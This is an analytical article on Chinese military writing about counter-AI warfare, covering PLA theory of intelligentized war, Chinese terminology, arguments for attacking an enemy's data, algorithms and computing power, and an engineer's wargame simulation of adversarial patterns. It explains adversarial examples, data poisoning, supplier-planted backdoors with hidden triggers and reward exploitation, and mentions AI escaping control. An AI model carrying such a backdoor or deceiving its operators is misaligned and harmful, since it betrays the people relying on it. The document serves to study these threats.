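# Chinese military writing on attacking an opponent's AI with adversarial machine learning

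## Intelligentized warfare, adversarial attacks and the Chinese sources

Counter-AI warfare is the attempt to deceive, degrade or disable the artificial intelligence (AI) on which an opponent's forces rely. Officers and academics of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, discuss it in the military press and journals. Engineers in Chinese universities and defence firms publish research on some of the techniques it would need. Many of those techniques come from adversarial machine learning, the study of how an attacker can make a trained model fail. The military discussion is based on a Chinese theory about how war changes and is hard to follow without it.

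### The forms of warfare

Chinese military theorists divide history into successive "forms of warfare" (战争形态). *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a comparison of Chinese and Russian military thought, lists the four that Chinese writers usually recognise: cold weapons, hot weapons (firearms and explosives), mechanization and informatization. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and striking, comes next. In this scheme, which has Marxist roots, material conditions determine the form of war, and an army that does not adapt to it loses. The Party and PLA leadership define the prevailing form, and planners build China's military strategic guidelines around it.

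The Japanese analyst Iida (飯田, 2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, summarises how the PLA's Academy of Military Science explained the shift from mechanized to informatized war in its 2013 book *The Science of Military Strategy*. In this account, war consists of matter, energy and information. Mechanized armies won by using matter and energy to destroy people and equipment. In informatized war, sensors, networks and precision-guided weapons form a single "operation system" (作战体系). According to Puranen and Kukkola, the aim is to paralyse the enemy's system rather than annihilate his forces, by striking its command posts and radars and disrupting its flows of information. Much of counter-AI warfare seems to extend this idea, because software that interprets sensor data is another part whose failure could stop the whole system.

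Zhang and Meng (张 and 孟, 2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a newspaper article on how intelligentized war changes military thinking, illustrate how much PLA writers expect of AI software. They imagine algorithms that judge whether incoming information is reliable and current, discard the noise, and give the commander a ranked selection instead of raw data. The commander then compares options by their estimated odds and settles for a satisfactory plan, since the best one keeps changing. Anyone who could fool such a filter would control what the commander sees. At the American research institute RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, identify integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization, which suggests that AI would be spread through the force rather than confined to a few special weapons.

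Officially, the prevailing form of war is still informatized. Takagi, in *New Tech, New Concepts*, dates the Chinese government's first mention of intelligentized warfare to 2019, while Puranen and Kukkola find the shift already anticipated in the military strategy published in 2015. In December 2024 the Taiwanese analysts Chai and Hsieh (翟 and 謝, 2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, thought that the PLA might change its guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. The official language of late 2026 shows little sign of that change. *PLA Daily*'s commentary of 1 October, *军规先于算法* (2026), still describes intelligentized war as only beginning to emerge (初现端倪), and adds that a technical lead does not turn into fighting power without changes in organisation, tactics and command.

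Some Chinese scholars doubt that a new form of war is coming. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia and Wang (贾 and 王, 2020), two civilian specialists in international relations, describe present AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They argue that it makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets them work in decentralised networks, and speeds up decisions. They conclude that the result is informatized war with intelligent units in it. If they are right, fooling an enemy's AI is a useful addition to jamming and camouflage, but if the stage theory is right, it is an attack on the capability that decides the war.

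### American programmes and AlphaGo

The standard account of where the idea came from is Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Kania, the PLA had struggled through the earlier revolution in information technology and feared a second "generational gap" with the United States, so its researchers watched American projects closely. They followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy to gain a new military advantage through AI, robotics and autonomy. They also studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that was meant to help a commander by generating courses of action, comparing them and predicting their results.

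In the spring of 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, and the PLA held high-level seminars on the match. Kania found that influential strategists took the result as proof that AI could one day share in command decisions as well as sort data. One Chinese commentary compared the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. The comparison omits deception, since both Go players see every stone and neither can falsify the other's view. In war each side tries to mislead the other, and counter-AI warfare is largely concerned with ways of doing so.

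Kania also wrote that the PLA had worked since the 1990s on "trump card" weapons (杀手锏) aimed at weak points in American battle networks, and she expected this asymmetric approach to carry over to AI. Her example was using drone swarms to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences, not deceiving a model. But an army used to looking for weak points in a network would sooner or later look for them in the AI inside it. She also warned that PLA commanders who hoped big data would make their decisions "scientific" might come to depend on systems that were bound to make mistakes.

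### What an adversarial attack is

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixels of an aerial photograph, and returns a label, such as "tank" or "lorry". It labels the photograph correctly if f(x) = y, where y is the true label. An attacker takes a correctly labelled photograph and adds a small change d, whose size ‖d‖ may not exceed a limit e. Size can be measured as the largest change to any single pixel. The altered photograph x + d is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it incorrectly.

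In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do:

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular false label t beforehand and has to obtain that one:

f(x + d) = t, with ‖d‖ ≤ e

A tank crew that only wants to escape notice needs an untargeted attack, but making the enemy's AI identify the tank as an ambulance takes a targeted one. Targeted attacks are harder because any other wrong answer counts as a failure.

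Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect on a classifier's output. A simple classifier might multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight, sum the results, and label the picture "tank" if the total is above zero. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the weights average 0.01 in magnitude, and the total is 1.5. Changing one pixel by 0.02 moves the total by only about 0.0002. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the total. This reduces the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer labels the picture a tank, though a person would see hardly any difference. Modern neural networks are far more complicated, but many of them respond to small changes in a similar way. The attacker computes the gradient, a list of how strongly the model's error responds to each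 pixel, and changes each pixel in the direction that increases the error.

In the field, an attacker cannot edit the pixels in an enemy drone's images, so an adversarial patch or camouflage puts the pattern on the object itself, as a print or a coating. Its size and placement are usually limited, but its colours can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. The pattern also has to work from many angles and distances and in changing light, which is much harder than fooling a single stored image.

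Ordinary decoys do not fit this definition, although discussions of counter-AI warfare often include them. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) opens with an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in which the Red side set out dummy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real targets, and Blue gave away its positions by firing at them. A good dummy gun would also fool a human observer, whereas an adversarial example exploits a peculiarity of the model and may not fool a human at all.

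The attacks described so far happen while the model is in use and do not change it. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false. A navy that knows another is collecting pictures of its ships from the internet to train a recogniser can plant pictures with the wrong names attached. *PLA Daily* (解放军报, 2020), in an article of 7 May on the risks of military AI, warned that algorithms built on big data remain fragile in the face of "poisoned data" (有毒数据). Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a dishonest supplier might deliver a recogniser that passes every acceptance test but ignores any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. Someone with access to the finished model can also add a backdoor by altering the model directly.

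Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he knows the model's internals, as he might after capturing a drone intact and reading out its software. The 10,000-pixel calculation was a white-box attack because it relied on the weights. In a black-box attack, he doesn't know the internals. He may see only which of his vehicles draw fire and have to infer from that how the model behaves. He can also build a substitute model, design an attack against it, and hope for transfer, meaning that an attack made for one model also succeeds against another. Researchers commonly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, or robust accuracy, which is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

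In a 2024 study cited by Defense One, PLA researchers list data pollution, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks among the methods of "soft kill", which means disabling a system without physically destroying it.

### The Chinese terms

The basic term, 智能化, has several English translations. Kania chose "intelligentization" over the more natural "smart", partly because an article in the academy's journal *China Military Science* had used it and partly to keep the parallel with "informatization". Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) use "intelligent warfare" for the same concept in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*.

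Chinese writers do not seem to have settled on one name for operations against an enemy's AI. One term, 反智能化, adds the prefix 反 ("counter" or "anti") to 智能化, and literally means "counter-intelligentization", a word rarely used in English. Chinese military writers form other terms in the same way. On 21 July, *PLA Daily* (解放军报, 2021) discussed 反无人作战, "counter-unmanned operations", meaning defence against drones and similar systems. The prefix is also used on Taiwan, where the usual word for AI is slightly different. Chang's (張) *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article in a Taiwanese naval journal, urges Taiwan's navy to develop 反智慧化 methods, including polluted data and tactical decoys, against the PLA's AI. A more explicit term, 反人工智能作战, literally means "counter-artificial-intelligence operations". It is the closest to "counter-AI warfare", the phrase that Defense One uses and that English readers are most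 likely to meet, though Defense One does not give the original Chinese term.

算法对抗, "algorithm confrontation", is a wider term that covers any contest between opposing sides' algorithms. It can mislead computer scientists because 对抗 is also the usual Chinese translation of "adversarial" in "adversarial example", and an officer who writes of 算法对抗 may not mean anything so specific. A closely related term is 算法博弈, the "algorithm game", which Wang and Dotson (2019), in *算法博弈對共軍戰爭控制之影響*, trace to two articles of early 2019 by Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University.

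Chinese theorists associate each form of war with its own kind of supremacy. Mechanized armies sought superior firepower and manoeuvre, informatized armies sought information supremacy (制信息权), and intelligentized armies would seek 制智权, which Puranen and Kukkola translate as "supremacy of intelligence". They describe it as having better algorithms and more and better data than the enemy, and being able to disrupt enemy commanders' thinking. An article of 11 February in *PLA Daily* (解放军报, 2020) called 制智权 a key support for victory and tied it to advantages in data, computing power and algorithms, which later writers treated as targets. Its advice, however, was to build up one's own strength, so a text that uses the term is not necessarily about attacking an opponent's AI.

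The PLA publishes official definitions of military terms in its glossary, 军语. Kang and Jia (康 and 贾, 2026) reported in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* in November 2026 that a new edition was going out to the whole force, replacing the 2011 edition, with more than 80 per cent of the content renewed. They mention new entries for "saturation attack by unmanned swarms" and for bionic robots, but none for counter-AI operations. An expert who helped to compile the glossary told them that it meets the needs of joint operations under "informatized conditions".

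### How much authority the texts carry

Chinese military texts differ greatly in authority, though foreign readers sometimes treat anything a Chinese officer publishes as PLA policy. The most authoritative texts contain the least on this subject. They are the military strategic guidelines and the published military strategies, and the 2015 and 2019 strategies mention AI only briefly. The 2017 national AI plan lists defence, including support for command decisions, as a field of application but gives no detail. China has published no strategy document devoted to military AI, as Puranen and Kukkola point out, whereas Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for AI in its armed forces in 2022. Classified Chinese documents may exist, but public claims about counter-AI warfare have to rely on less authoritative texts.

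The next sources are teaching texts from two institutions. The Academy of Military Science works directly for the Central Military Commission, China's highest military command, and formulates strategy and doctrine. The National Defense University educates senior officers. Both have published books titled *The Science of Military Strategy*, which show at least what the PLA wants its officers to learn. In 2017, Kania found that several of the academy's authoritative texts alluded to intelligentization, but she saw no coherent or agreed theory behind it.

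Signed articles in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, rank below them. Much of the paper's writing on AI appears on its Military Forum page, and a good part of that is in a column called 智能化战争面面观. Defense One translates the title as "Intelligentized Warfare Panorama"; others prefer "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare". The column had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. Editors check the paper's contents against military and Party positions, so the PLA is content for its soldiers to read what it prints, but an article is not an order and does not necessarily reflect any plan.

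One instalment, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), considers how machines as intelligent as people would affect war. Rong and Hu both belong to the National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who has held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system, so the PLA takes them seriously. Yet most of the article consists of open questions: whether such machines would end war, deter it, or escape control. Its English translator found no visible follow-up in the PLA's later writing on AI, which had moved on to practical matters such as procurement. A column on deceiving enemy AI could likewise have eminent authors and little effect.

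Articles in military and defence-industry journals have more room for argument but usually carry less institutional weight. In *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向*, Tong and Huang (童 and 黄, 2024), who are based at an engineering institute in Chongqing, discuss "intelligent attack" and "intelligent defence" (智攻 and 智防) and end by suggesting how to build such forces faster. If anything, this is a hint that they think too little is being done.

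Engineering papers rank lowest as statements of policy, because an engineer may be writing to get a publication or a grant and may mention a battlefield only in the opening paragraph. But they are the only texts in the list that report tests. An engineer who claims that a painted pattern will blind a drone has to name the model, the images and the share of attempts that worked, details a columnist can leave out.

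## The case for attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power

Probably the fullest public case for counter-AI warfare appeared in *PLA Daily*'s Intelligentized Warfare Panorama column on 20 May 2025. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, identify it as 关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战 ("Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare") by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. As they read it, Kang and Li expect adversaries such as the United States to rely heavily on AI in a future war. Kang and Li therefore argue that the PLA should use asymmetric means to disrupt the enemy's algorithms and decision loops, as well as adopting AI itself.

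Defense One describes a plan to attack an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power. Engineers usually list these three as the things an AI system needs. A model learns from data, algorithms determine how it learns and how it turns an input into an answer, and computers have to run all of this fast enough to be useful.

### Why reliance on AI might be a weakness

PLA writers had a general argument for this kind of attack before they applied it to AI. *"集弱",换一种思路看对手* (Zhao Xiangang 赵先刚, *PLA Daily*, 1 April 2021) urges officers to "collect weaknesses" (集弱) by studying an opponent's weak points systematically and storing them in a "vulnerability library" (漏洞库), which the PLA can use to design tactics and weapons. Zhao contrasts this with the habit of copying whatever the opponent builds, or "you have it, so I have it too" (你有我也有), which he thinks gets in the way of developing asymmetric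 capabilities.

Zhao's main example is network-centric warfare, the American idea of joining sensors, commanders and weapons in a single network. Its supporters hold that a network's power grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhao counters with a rule from network management that complexity grows with the cube. If both rules held, a network with ten times as many nodes would have 100 times the power and 1,000 times the complexity. He concludes that an attacker who finds a fragile point in such a network can do great damage with little effort. He says Russia used this reasoning to develop a theory of "network-breaking warfare" (网络破袭战), based on destroying nodes, jamming navigation and attacking computer networks.

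Neither rule has been established by measurement, and a complex network is not necessarily fragile, since extra nodes can provide routes around a broken one. The argument works only where a failure spreads or the broken part is hard to replace. AI may meet that condition better than a communications network does. Drones of one type are likely to run the same model, so a pattern that fools one will probably fool the others, and the manufacturer may need weeks to retrain the model and reissue the software.

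Zhao's other example is the battle of Menglianggu in 1947. The Nationalists had 17 divisions in central Shandong against nine Communist infantry columns and one of special troops. But the elite 74th Division had advanced into mountains where its heavy weapons were a burden, and the Communists could concentrate five times its strength against it. Zhao concludes that strength depends on conditions, which an attacker can choose or change. He was not writing about AI, but the lesson easily applies to it. A model that performs well in the conditions of its training data may perform badly in others, and an enemy can influence which conditions it meets. Morris and colleagues report that Gao Kai, writing in the same newspaper two days after the counter-AI column, recommended that planners quantify an enemy's vulnerabilities and model its likely actions.

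The May 2020 *PLA Daily* article that warned of poisoned data also said that breaking into and sabotaging an enemy's systems is normal in war (常态), so good design alone cannot make military AI reliable. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who reviewed 52 Chinese articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, found that some writers saw AI's dependence on data as a vulnerability. They also found the idea that weaker states could use the new form of war to compete on more equal terms with stronger ones.

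A war over Taiwan would give the PLA a practical reason to attack an enemy's AI. In *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields of the future* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, Lyle Goldstein, a specialist on China's armed forces, describes the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan as "wake-up calls" for the PLA. Under that plan, large numbers of unmanned craft would meet a Chinese invasion force in the Taiwan Strait. Matching their numbers would not get the invasion fleet across, but confusing them might.

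The case is weakest on cost. Breaking the enemy's AI is attractive to a weaker side only if it costs less than the AI adds to the enemy's strength, and Defense One reports no figures on this. *PLA Daily*'s July 2021 article on drones pointed out that forces fighting unmanned systems can choose from many tools, cheap and expensive, old and new. It gave the example of Armenia, which used mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles against Azerbaijan's drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia lost that war, so having varied countermeasures does not guarantee that they will work or that there will be enough of them.

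### Corrupting the data

According to Defense One's summary, counter-data operations inject junk data, distort sensor readings, slip in corrupted training examples and change a vehicle's signature (how it appears to radar, heat sensors and cameras). The corrupted examples have no effect until the enemy trains a model on them, so the attacker has to plant them long before the battle or hope the enemy retrains its models during the war.

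Systems that keep learning during operations might shorten that wait. In February 2020, Zhao Guolin and two other PLA writers on electronic warfare proposed equipment that would learn from unfamiliar signals in this way. An enemy with similar equipment would be training it partly on the PLA's transmissions, and the PLA could choose what to transmit.

Crews falsify a signature by applying coatings that change how a surface reflects radar or gives off heat, and by fitting emitters that add signals. The column's aim is for one vehicle to reproduce the profile of another, down to its engine vibration. This thoroughness makes sense against software that compares several sensors. Suppose a camera, a radar and a heat sensor each mistake a decoy for a tank 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another. If the software reports a tank only when all three agree, the decoy succeeds 51 per cent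 of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Adding a vibration sensor that is just as easy to fool would reduce this to 41 per cent.

The same rule makes it easier to hide a real tank, because a disguise has to defeat only one of the three sensors. A disguise that defeats each sensor only 20 per cent of the time would prevent a unanimous report in 49 per cent of cases. An army that tightens its software against decoys will therefore overlook more real targets, so the attacker can benefit whether or not the army tightens it.

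*PLA Daily* carried the idea of deceiving machines with data four years before the counter-AI column. On the same page as Zhao Xiangang's article, Xu and Shi (许 and 史, 2021), in *警惕作战筹划中的"数据风险"*, predicted that data deception would spread from people to machines. They reasoned that autonomous weapons recognise targets, plan and strike based on what they have learned from data, so bad data can lead directly to bad actions. An enemy could create bad data by moving forces at short notice, hiding real targets and showing false ones, or simulating units that do not exist. Smart weapons "infected" with such data would behave unintelligently (非智行为).

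They spend most of their article warning Chinese planners about the data those planners use themselves. They call only at the end for a "data war" mentality, which includes making and using bad data to hide the PLA's intentions and disrupt the enemy's decisions.

Xu and Shi take their examples from outside computing. Before the Normandy landings, they write, the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy, bombed twice as many targets there and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs. A German analyst who assumed that the Allies concentrated their effort where they planned to land would have put the odds at two to one in favor of Calais. Yet his records would have been accurate, because the flights and bombing really took place. Xu and Shi recommend common data standards, careful entry and automatic screening, but these remedies find errors in data, so they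 would not have exposed this deception.

Xu and Shi also retell the battle of Maling in the fourth century BC, when the general Sun Bin had his retreating army light 100,000 cooking stoves on one day, 50,000 on the next and 30,000 on the day after. His opponent Pang Juan concluded that more than half the army had deserted, pursued it and died in an ambush. Xu and Shi blame him for relying on a single number when he could also have examined men, equipment, grain, horses and footprints. Trained classifiers are prone to a similar mistake. If nearly every picture of a missile launcher in the training data shows a forest road, a model may come to rely on the road, and an attacker who discovers this can fool the model without disguising the launcher.

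### Misleading the algorithm

Counter-algorithm operations use what Defense One calls "logic tricks and crafted inputs" and disturb a system's reward signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. The crafted inputs are presumably adversarial examples. Reward signals are used in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

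An enemy can exploit a badly chosen reward without touching the software. Suppose a search drone earns one point for each new suspicious object it inspects and ten for finding a real missile launcher. Inspecting an object takes two minutes if there are plenty nearby, while finding a launcher takes 30. In half an hour the drone can earn 15 points by inspecting objects, or ten by finding a launcher. An enemy who scatters enough cheap dummies can keep it inspecting them until its fuel runs out.

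Designers who test against decoys would probably notice this and change the points. Interfering directly with the reward is even harder, because many systems stop learning before deployment and no longer calculate rewards in the field. Against such a system, the attacker would have to corrupt the training beforehand or work out from the drone's behaviour what its designers rewarded.

According to Defense One, PLA commentary casts joint operations as a contest of algorithm against algorithm. The commentary advises planners to test how the enemy's algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvre in unexpected ways. Testing presumably means showing the enemy's system different targets and movements and recording how it responds. Unexpected manoeuvres can help because a model trained on past behaviour is often less accurate when that behaviour changes.

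Unexpected manoeuvre requires the least technical knowledge of all the proposals, but a commander who avoids what the enemy's software predicts may also have to avoid the best option. Armies are predictable partly because some roads, landing beaches and hours of the day are better than others. The advantage may also be brief, since the enemy can add the new behaviour to the software's training data.

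Chinese writing about a contest of algorithms does not always refer to deceiving an opponent's model. In *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?* (January 2026), Pei and Shi (裴 and 石, 2026), of the National Defense University, report a view among experts that "algorithm confrontation" will become more important. They discuss the race between drones and counter-drone defences, and mention a Swedish system that lets one soldier control a hundred drones and Merops, an American counter-drone system that uses AI to recognise and lock on to targets. In a fight between such systems, the side with the better tracking and coordination software could win without deceiving the other's model. The article is evidence that PLA academics expect software to decide more battles, but only weak evidence that they are interested in adversarial attacks.

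### Destroying or overloading the computers

Kang and Li propose hard and soft kill against computing power. The hard kill consists of physical attacks and cyberattacks on data centres and the links to them. Its effect depends on where the enemy runs its models. If a headquarters uses a distant data centre to sort satellite images, cutting the link stops the sorting, but a drone with its own processor can keep recognising targets after it loses contact.

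For the soft kill, they want to flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, which ties up scarce computing power and slows the enemy's decisions. An air-defence computer that can assess 100 radar contacts a second might normally receive 80. If the attacker adds 40 false ones, 120 arrive each second and the backlog grows by 20 a second. After a minute, 1,200 contacts are waiting, and the computer needs 12 seconds to reach a new one. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time.

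Plain noise can hide real contacts, but it overloads the computer only if the radar's software misclassifies it as objects that need assessing. Engineers can also program the computer to assess the most dangerous-looking contacts first and drop the rest. The attacker must then make his false contacts look dangerous, which again requires falsifying signatures.

### Why attack all three at once

According to Defense One, the column concludes that attacking data, algorithms and computing power together is the most reliable way to "break intelligence". The main reason is probably that each can make up for damage to the others. If the data are false but the computers have spare capacity, the enemy can run a second model and compare the answers. If one algorithm fails on a strange input, good data from other sensors may expose the mistake. A combined attack leaves the enemy with less of all three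 to use for checks and repairs. An attacker who doesn't know which method will work also has a better chance if he tries several.

However, simultaneous attacks could interfere with each other. Deception needs the enemy's system to be working and trusted, while jamming and bombing stop it from working and warn its operators. A missile that destroys a data link also cuts off the false reports travelling over it, and heavy noise may drown out a careful imitation of an engine. Planners could avoid this by aiming the attacks at different parts of the enemy's force or by putting them in sequence, for example by deceiving the sensors until the assault began and only then attacking the computers. The column's slogan is therefore more convincing as a plan for a whole campaign than as advice for attacking a single system.

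### From building the three to attacking them

Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng organised their February 2020 article on building up supremacy of intelligence (制智权) around the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an American model of how a fighter makes decisions. They wrote that informatized war had people in the loop, while intelligentized war has data in the loop, so the two sides compete first for control of data. They assigned a strength to each stage: data for detection, computing power for judgement, algorithms for decisions and weapons for action.

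An army with all three of these resources would complete its decision loop so efficiently that the enemy would keep observing and orienting without ever reaching a decision. Kang and Li want much the same result, but they would corrupt what the enemy observes and slow down its computers, whereas Li and Zhao rely on being faster. If one side's advantage comes from these resources, the other side can offset it by acquiring them too or by damaging its opponent's.

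Chinese writers had drawn that conclusion by the end of 2020. In a sample of 52 articles, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found writers who expected that operations to deny or degrade an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power would become more prominent. The sample shows that the idea was circulating, but not how many officers held it or whether anyone was acting on it.

The 2024 PLA study of soft-kill techniques that Defense One cites also lists a technical term, "reversal". Defense One does not explain the term, but it may refer to reverse engineering, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its outputs. Tong and Huang, also writing in 2024, looked for a "balance point" in intelligentized war, but their abstract names no technique for attacking a model.

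### Old deception and new techniques

To separate new ideas from old ones, the table shows whether each method in the column, the commentary and the 2024 study would still work if the enemy replaced its trained model with a human analyst.

| Method | What it owes to machine learning | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating another vehicle's signature | Nothing, unless the attacker designs the pattern against a model | Camouflage and dummy equipment |
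| Junk data and false contacts | Little, since a flood of reports can overwhelm a human staff too | Chaff, decoys and false radio traffic |
| Corrupted training samples | Data poisoning | False reports from double agents |
| Backdoors | Hidden triggers in trained models | Sabotage of equipment before delivery |
| Crafted inputs | Adversarial examples | No close counterpart |
| Disturbed reward signals | Reinforcement learning | Luring a commander with a false opportunity |
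| Unexpected manoeuvre | Poor performance on unfamiliar inputs | Surprise |
| Attacks on data centres and links | Nothing | Attacks on headquarters and communications |

Most of what an ordinary unit could do with paint, dummies, jammers and missiles is therefore old, and PLA writers openly connect it to traditional thought. The July 2021 article on counter-unmanned operations quotes Sun Tzu and recommends avoiding the enemy's strength and striking where he is weak (避实击虚). Kuang Dong (况冬, 2020), in *攻心者胜*, which appeared on the same page as Li and Zhao's article, reminded readers that attacking the mind ranks above attacking cities. He wanted psychological attacks to concentrate on enemy commanders and their headquarters, and the traditional methods he listed include tempting a general with gain to cloud his judgement. Keeping a search drone occupied with dummies does much the same to a machine.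 Goldstein also noticed this continuity, remarking that the Chinese see warfare as constantly evolving "while still retaining various traditional elements".

Still, an old trick may affect a machine differently. A human analyst who has shot at one dummy gun can warn colleagues within minutes, but a fielded model will repeat the mistake until someone notices and changes the model. If the model's output goes straight to a weapon, people may not have time to notice. If Xu and Shi's prediction refers to cases like these, it describes something more than camouflage.

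AI can also speed up radar identification while introducing a new weakness. Chinascope's *People's Daily: AI Revolutionizes Electronic Warfare* (2026) summarises a Chinese article on systems that identify enemy radars. Older systems compare a signal with a stored library of threats, and may take hours to analyse one that is not in it. Systems with AI can analyse an unknown signal as it arrives. But a system that has to classify unfamiliar signals at once can misclassify them with high confidence, where an older system would have found no match. An opponent could design a signal to produce that error.

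The methods that draw on machine learning also require the most knowledge of the enemy's system. A crew can put up a dummy gun without knowing anything about the software in the drone overhead, but poisoning, backdoors and crafted inputs all require some access to the enemy's model, its training data or its supplier, or at least a good substitute for the model. Defense One's account of the column includes no test of any of these methods, so evidence that they would work has to come from the engineers.

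## The engineers' case that adversarial examples can break a kill chain

*The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022) is probably the most explicit public argument for using adversarial examples as a weapon. Yuwei Chen, who worked at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research institute in the state aviation industry, published it in the workshop proceedings of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Most military research on adversarial examples stops once the recognition software gives a wrong answer, but Chen tried to follow the effects through a whole operation. Chen reasons that armies are adopting AI to shorten their kill chains, so a pattern that fools the AI would lengthen an enemy's kill chain again or keep it from closing. The "risk" in the title is that an enemy could do the same to one's own side.

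The paper seems to exist in two versions. Chen (2022), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples in Wargames*, makes much the same argument about games, with the OODA loop in place of the kill chain and missed game goals in place of failed combat missions. Both versions start on page 100 of the same conference volume, so a reader who finds only the milder one could think the paper is about computer games.

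### Where a pattern could enter the six steps

Chen takes the kill chain from American targeting doctrine, which has six steps, and adds up the time each one needs:

T = T(find) + T(fix) + T(track) + T(target) + T(engage) + T(assess)

To find a target, a force turns an order into a search, sends satellites or aircraft over an area, and nominates possible targets from what they collect. Leaving cyberattacks aside, Chen thinks an adversarial example can work at this stage only if it is on the object when the sensors record it. The software that nominates targets may then assess the object incorrectly, and the force may assign too few resources to keep looking.

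To fix the target, sensors observe the object more closely, and software determines what it is and exactly where it is. A pattern or coating on the object's surface could defeat this step too. If the software never identifies the object, T(fix) becomes infinite and the kill chain cannot be completed.

Tracking means keeping the target under observation. Chen thinks AI matters little at this step and leaves the time unchanged, but the sensors keep recording the pattern and pass it to later software with each update.

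In the "target" step, the staff rank the targets, choose when to strike, check the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and issue the order. Chen thinks attacks at this step are often deadlier than attacks at earlier steps, because the attacker could pick any AI module that supports the decision. After the strike, software may help to assess the damage, and an attack on that software could lead a commander to bomb a target that is already destroyed or leave a working radar alone.

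Chen concludes that finding, fixing, targeting and assessing would all take longer. Since the other two terms stay the same, the total must rise, but the formula doesn't show by how much.

The account of targeting overstates what an adversarial example can do. The example acts only on a model that receives the altered image. A detector reduces that image to the word "warehouse" and a pair of coordinates, so planning software that doesn't also work from the images receives the false label but not the adversarial pattern. The label may well lead to a bad decision, but it doesn't let the attacker control whichever module he chooses.

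Chen and a colleague, Shiyong Chu, later tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as a planning aid in *Large Language Models in Wargaming* (Chen and Chu, 2024), a study they said had no military purpose. They asked GPT-4 for advice during a simulated strike on a command building, then garbled the messages with misspellings, strings of nonsense and distances in millimetres instead of nautical miles. GPT-4 corrected the errors and gave much the same advice. However, a fooled detector would supply a well-formed false report, which is harder to catch than a typing error.

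Adding up the times also assumes that each step waits for the one before it. The U.S. Air Force notes in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* that its staffs sometimes carry out the steps in parallel. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), in an edition of the manual that Chen cites, require planning and execution to run simultaneously or on a compressed timeline. Suppose a force needs four minutes to locate a target and ten to get its strike aircraft ready. In sequence, the two jobs take 14 minutes, or 19 if a pattern adds five minutes to the search. If they run in parallel, they take ten minutes with or without the pattern.

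### The simulated air raid

To quantify the argument, Chen simulated an air raid in *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial wargame. Blue attacks an airfield with F-35 fighters, supported by reconnaissance satellites, an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone and an E-3 early-warning aircraft. Red defends it with ground-based air defences and F-22 fighters. The named aircraft on both sides are American.

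In the first version, the airfield has no disguise. The RQ-180 finds and locates it almost at once, and the F-35s take off and destroy the target about six minutes into the mission.

In the second version, Red has used textures and spotlights to put adversarial patterns on the target. The drone scans the buildings, but Blue's software does not recognise them as a target. Blue's commander knows from other intelligence that there is a target in the area, so the drone goes back for a closer look. It identifies the target from about three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) away, and Red's air defences shoot the drone down. Red now knows what Blue intends, and Blue's commander calls off the attack.

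| Measure | No pattern | With adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Location time | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Total mission time | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Munitions used | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |

Detection took 357 seconds longer and location 704 seconds longer. If the two steps ran in sequence, as the formula assumes, they account for 1,061 seconds, about 18 of the 25 added minutes. Chen does not break down the other seven minutes. The patterns interfered only with finding and fixing the target, so the simulation did not test the claims about targeting and assessment.

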